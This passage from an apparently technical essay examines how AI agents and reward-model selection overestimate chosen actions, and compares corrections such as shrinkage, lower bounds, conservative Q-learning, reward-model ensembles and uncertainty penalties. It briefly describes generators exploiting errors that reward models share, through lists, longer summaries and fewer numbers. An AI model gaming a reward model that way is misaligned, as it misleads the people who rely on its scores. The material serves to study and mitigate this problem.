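| 1 familiar, 1 novel | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 7 familiar, 1 novel | 26% | 4% | 1.09 | 1.22 |
| 4 familiar, 4 novel | 74% | 26% | 0.76 | 1.02 |

With shrinkage, adding one novel action to seven familiar ones raises the average true value of the chosen action from 1.21 to 1.22, instead of lowering it to 1.09. The agent takes the novel action only when its score is high enough to outweigh the noise.

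Shrinkage can favour a novel action, whereas a lower bound always penalises uncertainty. If the familiar action scores −1 and the novel one −2, their posterior means are −0.8 and −0.4, so the agent takes the novel action. When every familiar option looks worse than average, an action the agent knows little about is the better choice.

Different priors can also change the ranking. If novel actions are on average worse than familiar ones by 1, the novel action that scored 2.0 has a posterior mean of $-1 + 0.2 \times 3 = -0.4$.

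Candidates with the same prior and error distribution keep their ranking under the normal model, but they may not under other models. The average true value can decrease near the top of the ranking, as it did in some of Gui and colleagues' code-generation tests. The correct posterior mean would then favour a candidate just below the top.

### Estimating the prior and the error size

*Empirical Bayes* methods estimate the prior from the scores. If the errors are independent of the true values, the variance of the scores is $t^2+s^2$. A developer who knows $s$ can subtract $s^2$ from the observed variance to get $t^2$, and use the average score as $\mu$. *Valuing Winners* uses this method, with a separate weight $t^2/(t^2+s_i^2)$ for each option.

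The *James–Stein estimator* of 1961 is closely related. In the version that shrinks $n$ scores towards their average, the weight is

$$1 - \frac{(n-3)\,s^2}{\sum_i (\hat{Q}_i - \bar{Q})^2},$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is the average score. For four or more independent normal scores with the same known error size, the total squared error is on average lower than that of the raw scores, whatever the true values are. The guarantee covers the sum over all the candidates, so the estimate for one outstanding candidate can still get worse.

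A puzzle in the comments on Muehlhauser's post is a good worked example. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labelled with a number of coins. One is labelled 50, which is exact. On each of the other nine, the label is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. Those labels are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Should we take the box labelled 60?

1. The nine noisy labels average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5.
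2. The difference between two such rolls has a variance of 66.5, which leaves $t^2 = 5.0$.
3. The weight on a label is $5.0/71.5 = 0.07$.
4. The box marked 60 has a posterior mean of $48.6 + 0.07 \times 11.4 = 49.4$, so the exact box is slightly better.

Every noisy box held 45 coins, so this was the right choice. But the James–Stein weight for the same labels is 0.30, which puts the box marked 60 at 52.0 and leads to the wrong choice. Nine labels are too few to estimate reliably how much the contents vary.

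An agent with eight commands at one step has the same problem. If $t$ and $s$ are equal, the estimate of $t^2$ is zero or negative about one time in six, and shrinkage then gives every command the same value. Pooling the within-step variation from many steps gives a much more stable estimate, if the steps are similar enough to share one value of $t$.

More elaborate models shrink some estimates less than others. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) does this by combining a spread common to all experiments with a factor for each one. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman recalls that he and two colleagues arrived at a hierarchical Bayesian correction in 2007, independently of Smith and Winkler.

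We can estimate the weight more directly from recorded outcomes. In the normal model, $\lambda$ is the slope of a line that predicts true values from scores. In the invented test of a coding agent described earlier, random candidates scored 55% and succeeded 52% of the time, while those chosen as the best of eight scored 72% and succeeded 61% of the time. The score rose by 17 points and the success rate by 9, so $\lambda \approx 9/17 \approx 0.53$. Even with 400 runs in each group, the 95% interval for $\lambda$ extends from about 0.1 to 0.9.

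### Objections to the prior

Muehlhauser calls the Bayesian solution "rather straightforward". Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagrees in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*. He accepts that the method may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on both its past estimates and the results. But charities rarely have such data, and many of the causes they compare are new. Without the data, people assume that all possibilities are equally likely, or use their intuition as the prior. Smith argues that "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution", and that the calculation makes guesswork look rigorous. He calls this a *wrong-way reduction*, David Chapman's term for tackling a hard problem with a simple solution that requires something we don't have.

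A coding agent's familiar actions are close to the case in which Smith accepts the method, because the developer can record thousands of scores and outcomes. His objection is much stronger for novel actions, since no one has seen how they turn out. The developer could use as the prior the average and spread of outcomes from earlier commands when they were new to the evaluator. This assumes that the next unfamiliar command resembles the previous ones, which may be false for a new kind of tool.

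Ignoring the prior doesn't avoid the problem either. Choosing by raw score is equivalent to using the formula and letting $t$ grow without limit. That means assuming a command's chance of success could be anything, which no developer believes. Smith could reply that the agent doesn't have to rely on a single formula. He recommends checking whether an option looks good under several models, and preferring options whose results we can soon observe.

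A developer can follow the first of these suggestions by asking how wrong the assumptions would have to be to change the choice. In the two-action example, the novel action is chosen only if its error is below 1.22 instead of 2, or if novel actions are better than familiar ones by more than 0.5 on average. If either is plausible, a person should probably look at the command. Otherwise, the agent can take the familiar action without an exact prior.

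A developer who misjudges the error size in the same way for every candidate will predict the wrong value for the chosen action, but the choice itself won't change. With eight candidates and $t = s = 1$, the top score averages 2.01 and the true value of the choice averages 1.01. A developer who believes that $s$ is 0.5 will predict 1.61 on average, and one who believes it is 2 will predict 0.40. But suppose both actions in the two-action example have errors of 1, while the developer still believes they are 0.5 and 2. The agent then takes the familiar action, worth 0.5 on average, over the novel one, worth 1.0. Shrinkage with the wrong relative error sizes can therefore lead to a worse choice than no shrinkage.

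*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* suggests that people's priors are usually too wide, because they reflect ignorance. Shrinking scores towards a prior that is too wide leaves some of the overestimate in place.

Systematic error is harder to deal with, because repeated scoring doesn't reveal it. Suppose the true values, the judge's systematic errors and its random errors each have a variance of 1 among the candidates. From repeated scores, a developer can estimate the random variance as 1. Subtracting it from the total of 3 gives an estimate of 2 for $t^2$, the variance of the true values, which is actually 1. The estimated weight is then $2/3$, twice the correct $1/3$, and it stays at twice the correct weight however many scores the developer averages.

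A slope calculated from outcomes avoids this mistake, because it reflects both kinds of error. For GPT-5 as a judge, Landesberg's results imply a slope, and so a weight, of about 0.4. But if the judge overrates a particular kind of command, one slope for all commands won't correct the choice. The developer has to recognise that kind of command and estimate its prior and weight separately.

### Weighting comparisons by their record

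Gao and colleagues used a form of shrinkage when training their agents for text games. At each step, their critic picked the best of four proposed actions, and training made the generator more likely to propose that action. They added a *reliability gate*, which set how much each comparison counted, because the critic was unreliable when its values for the actions were close together.

To test the critic, they replayed a game up to a random step, tried a different action there, and compared the two final results. A pair counted as +1 if only the critic's preferred action led to success, −1 if only the other did, and 0 if the results were the same. They sorted the pairs into three groups according to the difference between the critic's values. A group with $m$ pairs from the previous four rounds of training and an average result of $g$ received the weight

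$$w = \frac{m}{m+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05},$$

limited to between 0 and 1, or 0 if there were fewer than 20 pairs.

The first factor has the form of a posterior weight. If single results have variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $m$ results has an error variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and

$$\frac{t^2}{t^2+\sigma^2/m} = \frac{m}{m+\sigma^2/t^2}.$$

The constant 40 therefore corresponds to $\sigma^2/t^2$, and the prior expectation is that following the critic brings no gain. With 40 pairs and an average result of 0.08, the gate halves the average to 0.04 and sets the weight to 0.8.

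In ScienceWorld, Gao and colleagues compared the gate with fixed weights. The table gives the percentage of 284 test games that the agent completed after 36, 48 and 60 rounds of training.

| Weight on comparisons | Round 36 | Round 48 | Round 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set by the gate | 40.8 | 45.8 | 54.9 |
| Full weight on all | 35.6 | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| Full weight on the largest differences only | 34.9 | 43.0 | 48.6 |
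| Ordinary training, no comparisons | 32.4 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

By round 60, giving every comparison full weight had lost most of the benefit of using comparisons, because the agent learned as much from the critic's near-random preferences as from its reliable ones. Using only the largest differences worked better, but this version relied on them from the start, before the critic had a good record, and ignored the little information in the smaller differences.

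Each row is a single training run. Two other runs with the gate had lower final results, the lowest being 50.4%, so the gate's typical advantage is probably smaller than in the table. The gate affected only what the generator learned, and the generator acted alone in the test games. The experiment therefore supports weighting an evaluator's preferences by their past accuracy, but it doesn't test shrinkage as a way of choosing commands.

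### When correction helps and when it hurts

*Valuing Winners* compared shrinkage with other corrections in simulated experiments, where a company tests two versions of something on 20 to 100 people and adopts the one with the better average. When the versions' true averages were equal or close, the method that came closest to removing the overestimate was to choose a version using half of the data, estimate its value on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. When the true averages differed by at least 0.8 standard deviations of individual outcomes, the uncorrected average was best on every measure.

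Shrinkage can overcorrect when one option really is far better than the others. In Smith and Winkler's example with true values of −3, 0 and 3 and errors of 1, the winning estimate averages 3.01 and the chosen option's true value averages 2.95, so the estimate is only about 0.06 too high. The spread of the true values implies a weight of about 0.9, which would shrink the average winning estimate to 2.71, about 0.24 too low. The proof that shrinkage removes the disappointment still holds, because it averages over many sets of options drawn from the prior, and this is a single set with an unusually good winner.

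In another simulation, based on data from Optimizely, a platform for testing web pages, 82% of the versions had no effect. Shrinkage gave the lowest mean squared error when there were few versions to compare, but corrections that repeatedly resample the data did better with more versions, up to ten.

None of the corrections led to better choices than the uncorrected averages. For shrinkage, the set-up almost guaranteed this. With two versions, one average lies above their midpoint and the other below, so shrinking both towards it cannot reverse their order. With more versions, the groups were the same size, so the averages were about equally reliable and would shrink by similar proportions, which rarely changes their order. These results therefore don't count against using shrinkage when an evaluator is much less reliable on some commands than on others.

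Splitting the data made the choices worse because each choice used only half of it. With 50 people per version and a true difference of half a standard deviation, a company that uses all the data picks the wrong version 0.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% if it uses half. Corrections can also make an estimate less certain, so a company that switches only when it is confident that the new version beats the old one may reject a real improvement.

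## Penalising uncertainty and staying near familiar actions

An agent that takes the action with the highest posterior mean will sometimes choose one whose value is very uncertain. A *pessimistic* agent does this less often because it lowers each estimate by an amount that grows with the estimate's uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest *lower bound*.

### Where pessimism and shrinkage disagree

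In the example with one familiar and one novel action, the familiar action scored 1.0 and had a posterior mean of 0.8. Suppose the novel action scores 4.5 instead of 2.0. In the normal model, the true value of an action given its score has standard deviation $ts/\sqrt{t^2+s^2}$, and the lower bound here is the posterior mean minus this standard deviation.

| Action | Score | Posterior mean | Posterior deviation | Lower bound |
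|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Novel | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Shrinkage picks the novel action, which needs a score above 4.0 to win. Pessimism raises that threshold to 6.2, so the familiar action wins.

If the model is right, refusing the novel action loses 0.1 on average. The next table gives the average loss over many choices from the same three pools.

| Pool | Novel action wins, by posterior mean | Novel action wins, by lower bound | True value of choice, by posterior mean | True value of choice, by lower bound |
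|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 familiar, 1 novel | 50% | 33% | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 7 familiar, 1 novel | 4% | 0.7% | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| 4 familiar, 4 novel | 26% | 9% | 1.02 | 0.99 |

Pessimism costs at most 0.04 here, and its choices are still better than those made by raw score in all three pools.

### When refusing is worth the loss

A small loss can be worth accepting if the score leaves out some of the harm an action can do. A coding agent's critic predicts whether the tests will pass, so a command that fails harmlessly and one that fails and deletes the user's photographs both count as 0. Suppose that, in the two-action example, an action also does this kind of damage whenever its true value is below −0.5. The chance is 5.9% for the novel action and 0.2% for the familiar one. Refusing the novel action is then worthwhile if the harm from the damage exceeds about 1.8 on the same scale, which is less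 than twice the standard deviation of the true values.

Refusing the novel action also protects against a wrong model. The novel action's lead of 0.1 disappears if the standard deviation of its error is 2.15 instead of 2, or if novel actions are worse than familiar ones by 0.13 on average. Suppose they are worse by 1 on average and the developer doesn't know. With one action of each kind available, choosing by posterior mean is then worth −0.03 on average, compared with 0 for always taking the familiar action and 0.06 for choosing by lower bound.

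If the value already includes every consequence and the developer trusts the model, there is no reason to refuse a command just because it is unfamiliar. Including the possible damage explicitly in the value would be better than refusing, but a developer can rarely list everything that an unfamiliar command might break.

A lower bound is a poor forecast of an action's value. The familiar action's lower bound is 0.35, but actions with the same score are worth 0.8 on average. An agent that chooses by lower bound should still report the posterior mean as its forecast, which remains correct on average because the choice depends only on the scores.

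### Why a lower bound limits the loss

Much of the theory applies pessimism to raw scores, so it needs no prior. Suppose a developer can give each action $a$ a margin $\Gamma(a)$ and be confident that every score is within its margin of the true value. The agent takes the action $c$ with the highest $\hat{Q}(a) - \Gamma(a)$. If $k$ is the best action, then

$$Q_c \;\ge\; \hat{Q}_c - \Gamma_c \;\ge\; \hat{Q}_k - \Gamma_k \;\ge\; Q_k - 2\Gamma_k.$$

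The first and last steps hold because the scores are within their margins, and the middle step holds because $c$ has the highest lower bound. The agent therefore loses at most $2\Gamma_k$, twice the margin of the best action, however wide the other margins are. An agent that takes the action with the highest raw score can lose up to $\Gamma_k + \Gamma_c$, where $c$ is now the action with the highest raw score and may have the widest margin.

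Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved this for whole runs, where the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. They illustrate the problem with actions that appear in the data different numbers of times. For example, suppose single rewards have a standard deviation of 1. A good action is worth 1 and has 100 trials in the data, while a hundred other actions are worth 0 and have one trial each. The highest of those hundred results averages 2.5, so an agent that goes by average reward will almost certainly pick a worthless action. If the agent first subtracts three standard errors, the good action's score drops to about 0.7. A worthless action then needs a result above 3.7 to be chosen, and the chance that any of the hundred has one is about 1%.

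Pessimism removes an error that Jin and colleagues call a *spurious correlation*, which arises because the same data determine both the choice and the errors in the scores. The remaining loss comes from uncertainty about the good action itself. They proved that, in a class of linear problems, no method can reduce this loss by more than a factor that depends on the size of the problem.

The guarantee is most useful when the data cover a good action well. With margins of 1 for the familiar action and 4 for the novel one, the pessimistic choice can lose at most 2 if the familiar action is better, while choosing the highest score can lose up to 5. If the novel action is better, the pessimistic choice can lose up to 8, while choosing the highest score can still lose at most 5.

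The margins must also hold for all candidates at once. If the errors are independent and normal, 95% confidence requires margins of about 2.7 standard deviations for eight candidates and about 4 for a thousand. Margins that ignore the estimated variance can be much too wide. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares margins based only on the largest possible return with margins based on the estimated variance. If a command succeeds in 99 of 100 trials, the standard error is about one percentage point, but a margin that assumes the largest possible variance is five times as wide as one that uses the estimated variance.

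### Conservative Q-learning

Pessimism became popular in offline reinforcement learning, where a critic's inflated scores for unrecorded actions can spread through training. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a penalty to the critic's training loss. For each recorded state, the loss is

$$\alpha\Big(\log \sum_a e^{\hat{Q}(s,a)} \;-\; \text{average } \hat{Q} \text{ of the recorded actions}\Big) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\hat{Q}(s,a) - \text{target}\big)^2.$$

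The last term is ordinary Q-learning. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so reducing it mainly lowers the highest scores, while the subtracted average raises the scores of recorded actions. Suppose three actions score 1, 1 and 3, and the data contain only one of the actions that score 1. The penalty pushes the score of 3 down with a strength of 0.79, the unrecorded action's score of 1 down with 0.11, and the recorded action's score up with 0.89. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to fitting the target.

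Kumar and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions and with a large enough $\alpha$, the critic's estimate of its policy's average value is a lower bound, although the scores of individual recorded actions can still be too high. A simpler version, which lowers scores without raising those of recorded actions, gives a lower bound for every action. According to *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, this version tends to underestimate too much.

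They also measured the overestimation by subtracting each learned policy's actual return from the critic's prediction. The table gives the difference for three sets of recordings of Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

| Recordings | Conservative Q-learning | Simpler version | BEAR | Lowest of 20 critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
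| Medium policy | −7 | −157 | 4 | 885,000 |
| Medium and expert policies | −43 | −151 | 66 | 24,050 |
| Mixed policies | −11 | −23 | 1,399 | 2,470 |

Both versions of the method produced estimates that were slightly or moderately too low. Taking the lowest score from twenty critics is also pessimistic, but the estimates still grew out of control, so the critics must often have overrated the same actions.

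The method helped most when the recordings mixed good and bad behaviour. On a mixture of random and expert Hopper runs, it scored 110.5 and the next best method scored 11.1, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. On expert runs alone, it scored 109.9 and BEAR scored 110.3. With 1% of a large set of Atari recordings, it scored 14,012 in *Q\*bert*, compared with 384 for the next best method. With 10% of the recordings, it did worse than another method in two of five games.

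Implicit Q-learning later did better in the AntMaze tests, but conservative Q-learning is still a common point of comparison. Conservative Q-learning puts its penalty in the training loss, so it works only for critics that developers train on recorded actions. A prompted judge has no such loss, so developers have to penalise its scores when the agent chooses an action.

### Ensembles of reward models

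One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $R_1,\dots,R_k$ of one answer:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average minus $\lambda$ times the variance of the scores

Suppose five reward models score one answer 5, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all score a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher average, 1.8, but its lowest score is 1 and its penalised score with $\lambda = 0.5$ is 0.52, so both pessimistic rules pick the second. If all five models had mistakenly scored the first answer 5, both rules would have picked it.

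Coste and colleagues repeated the experiment in which a large gold reward model stands in for people. They trained five small proxies on the same comparisons, with different random seeds, and had them choose among up to 12,500 answers. All three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single proxy, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With correct labels, the gold score didn't fall under any of the rules as the pool of answers grew. With some labels wrong, it eventually fell when the proxies' scores were averaged, but not under the two pessimistic rules. Four or five proxies were enough, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked.

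Results with human preference data were less favourable to pessimism. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But given 16 answers to choose from, two reward models built from different language models scored different answers highest more than half the time.

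When a single reward model chose among summaries, its picks beat the generator's ordinary output 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five reward models built on the same language model raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five built on different language models raised it to 90%. The summaries were compared by a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may have shared some of the smaller models' errors. A separate judge, PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles' picks above those of single models.

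These gains came from plain averaging, which is not pessimistic. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between ways of combining the scores. Averaging was usually the best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse than the alternatives. Averaging removes part of the error without favouring familiar answers. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for using diverse reward models than for penalising disagreement.

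Neither averaging nor a penalty removes errors that all the models in an ensemble share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained generators to score well with the ensembles, one generator began using lists in about half its answers, although only 8% of answers in the preference data contained them. Another doubled the length of its summaries. A third, trained for factual accuracy, wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left fewer details that could be wrong. In each case, all the reward models gave the changed outputs higher scores. Selecting among a few candidates wouldn't change the outputs this much, but the same shared errors would still affect each choice.

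The disagreement between members also makes such errors look smaller than they are. Suppose each of five members has an error with standard deviation 1, and any two errors have a correlation of 0.8. The scores then differ from one another with a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{1-0.8} = 0.45$. The error of their average is twice as large:

$$\sqrt{0.8 + \frac{1-0.8}{5}} = 0.92.$$

Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the problem is worst far from the training data, where all members of an ensemble may extrapolate wrongly in the same way. The ensemble is therefore least likely to reveal errors on novel actions, where a developer most needs the warning.

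### Limiting how far selection moves the generator

Another approach needs no estimate of uncertainty for individual answers. Errors on rare answers do harm only if selection makes those answers much more common, so it is enough to limit how far selection can shift the generator's output. Huang and colleagues do this with InferenceTimePessimism. The algorithm aims for the distribution of answers $q$ that maximises

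$$\text{average score under } q \;-\; \frac{\beta}{2}\,(C - 1),$$

where $C$ is the coverage coefficient $\sum_a q(a)^2/p(a)$ and $p$ is the generator's own distribution. A larger $\beta$ keeps the choice closer to the generator. The best $q$ multiplies the generator's probability for each answer by a weight

$$w(a) = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{\hat{Q}(a) - \lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

so answers that score below a cutoff $\lambda$ drop out and the others gain in proportion to their lead over it. The algorithm approximates this distribution as follows:

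1. Draw $N$ answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff $\lambda$ at which the weights of these answers average 1.
3. Draw answers again, one at a time, and accept each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
4. Return the first answer accepted. If $N$ draws go by without one, return one more draw.

For example, suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$, the cutoff is 0.4 and the weights are 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. If these four are the only possible answers and are equally likely, the algorithm's target probabilities are 62.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 0. With $\beta = 0.05$, the target is always the top answer, as in best-of-n. With $\beta = 1$, the target probabilities range only from 34% down to 16%.

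If scores lie between 0 and 1, no weight can exceed $(1+\beta)/\beta$, which is 21 at $\beta = 0.05$. A flawed answer that the generator writes once in a thousand draws therefore has a probability of at most 2.1% under the target distribution, however many answers the algorithm draws. If that answer always gets the top score, best-of-n with a thousand candidates picks it 63% of the time. With eight candidates, best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most eight, so the limit of 21 would make no difference to most coding agents.

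Huang and colleagues proved that the average true value lost, compared with an ideal policy whose coverage coefficient is $C$, is at most about

$$\sqrt{C e^2} + \beta C + \frac{e^2}{\beta},$$

leaving out constants, where $e^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error. The middle term is the cost of staying close to the generator, and the last is the cost of trusting the scores. They balance at $\beta = e/\sqrt{C}$, which gives the $\sqrt{C e^2}$ limit mentioned earlier. For $C = 10$ and $e = 0.01$, that means a $\beta$ of about 0.003 and at least several hundred draws. Drawing more than necessary cannot break the guarantee, unlike with best-of-n, so the developer has to tune only $\beta$.

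In the GSM8K tests with Phi-3-Mini and the small OASST reward model, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the generator alone, while InferenceTimePessimism was 0.9% more accurate, with a margin of error of 0.9. So the algorithm prevented the loss of accuracy but got little or no benefit from the reward model. With the two strongest reward models, its accuracy gains were 12.0% and 12.4%, slightly smaller than those of best-of-n.

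The comparison favours the algorithm somewhat, because Huang and colleagues reported the best $\beta$ for each test but kept best-of-n at a single, very large pool size. A smaller pool might also have prevented most of the damage, since well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal when answers are either right or wrong.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* uses a separate penalty for each answer, which is adapted from a method for making agents curious. In that method, a small network learns to predict the output of a fixed network, and it predicts poorly on inputs unlike those it has seen. A curious agent gets a reward for finding such inputs. The paper reverses the sign, turning the reward into a penalty, and calls this *caution*.

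Their fixed network consists of the early layers of the reward model. The predictor learns to reproduce these layers' output on the generator's ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems. No one has to label these answers as right or wrong. When the agent chooses, the score of an answer is

$$\hat{Q}(a) - \lambda \times (\text{the predictor's squared error on } a).$$

The table gives the accuracy of the answer chosen from 512 candidates, using the reward model alone, the penalty alone, or both.

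| Test | Reward model | Penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 80.3% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 11.9% | 10.1% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 1.7% | 22.1% | 11.0% |

On GSM8K, adding the penalty to the reward model raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. But picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model was only 0.8 points less accurate than using both.

On the two harder tests, choosing answers by the penalty alone was more accurate than combining it with the reward model's score. On BIG-Bench Hard, adding that score halved the accuracy. The reward model must therefore have scored worse answers higher in these large pools, even after the penalty had removed some of the strangest ones. A weaker penalty cannot fix a reward model that ranks the top answers in the wrong order. For such problems, the developer should find a better reward model or stop using this one.

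The success of the penalty alone also raises doubts about what it measures. A lower bound should help by correcting the reward model's uncertain scores, but here an answer's familiarity was itself a sign that it was right. This may be because typical answers are more often correct than odd ones, which is also why a majority vote among answers can work. Alternatively, the penalty may have removed answers in the wrong format, as in the GSM8K example described earlier, because the predictor learned from answers that mostly ended with the required final line. Comparing caution with a majority vote and with a simple format check would help separate these explanations.

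Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more accurately, but final accuracy on GSM8K was lower with them (78.4% to 80.2%) than with smaller ones (81.3% to 82.2%). The researchers think the larger predictors also predicted the features of unusual answers well, so their errors no longer showed which answers were unusual. Predicting the output of a random network instead of the reward model's features was clearly worse, reaching at most 74.9%.

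The researchers consider InferenceTimePessimism too conservative because it limits all departures from the generator, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Their own penalty can treat two equally rare answers differently if one has features that the predictor has learned well. However, this penalty can still lead to a good answer being rejected just because it is unusual.

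### What pessimism costs

Any of these methods can reject the best action. As *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a pessimistic policy avoids actions the data cover poorly, even if their true value is high. When a coding agent is stuck on a task, such a policy may favour familiar commands that have already failed.

Extreme pessimism can leave an agent with no basis for choosing. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a method that gives each answer the lowest score from any reward function that fits the data. In one example, every answer gets 0 from at least one of these functions, so the good and bad answers tie. An agent facing such a tie should gather more evidence or ask a person.

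Most practical penalties don't give real lower bounds either. The predictor's error in caution measures distance between features, not percentage points of success, and an ensemble's spread leaves out errors its members share. The theory's guarantee requires valid margins, so it doesn't cover these methods as developers use them. To check a claimed bound, a developer can run many chosen actions, group them by bound, and see whether each group's success rate is at least as high as its bounds. The test should include enough novel actions to assess separately, since an average over mostly familiar actions would hide failures on the novel ones.

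The penalty can also be set to the wrong strength. When the researchers who developed caution varied the penalty's share of the final score on GSM8K, accuracy with 512 candidates was 72.5% at a share of 0.2, 81.0% at 0.8 and 79.8% at 1. A developer who tuned the share on GSM8K would keep part of the reward model's score, but using that score harmed results on BIG-Bench Hard. Conservative Q-learning is also sensitive to its settings. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) raised the method's total score on a set of walking and running tasks from 698.5 to 731.9 by changing the learning rate, the network's activation function and the number of actions sampled for the penalty.

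*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative offline training makes reasoning models exploit their reward models more when training continues online with new feedback. The argument concerns training, so it isn't evidence against using a lower bound to choose among finished candidates.

When an agent will face similar tasks again, the main drawback of penalising uncertainty may be that the agent never learns how the actions it avoids would have turned out. Reinforcement learning agents that can experiment safely usually add a bonus for uncertainty instead. Jin and colleagues note that their penalty is this bonus with the sign reversed.

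Suppose a familiar command succeeds 60% of the time, and a novel one succeeds either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal odds. The novel command's average is 50%, so trying it once costs 10 percentage points on that task. If it succeeds, the chance that it is the good kind rises to 90%, and its expected success rate on the next task is 82%. If it fails, the agent returns to the familiar command. The trial succeeds half the time, so it raises the expected success rate on each later task by

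$$0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.60) = 11 \text{ percentage points}.$$

One later task is therefore enough to make the trial worthwhile. Neither a pessimistic agent nor one that ranks actions by posterior mean would ever run it.

The calculation assumes that a failed trial does no harm beyond one task and that the agent or its developer uses the result. Both assumptions are realistic when a coding agent works in a disposable copy of a project and the developer regularly retrains the critic. On a user's only copy, a failed trial may destroy something valuable, and the result can't improve an evaluator that is never updated. So a weak penalty on uncertainty, or even a bonus, makes sense where the agent can undo its actions, and a strong penalty makes sense where it can't.
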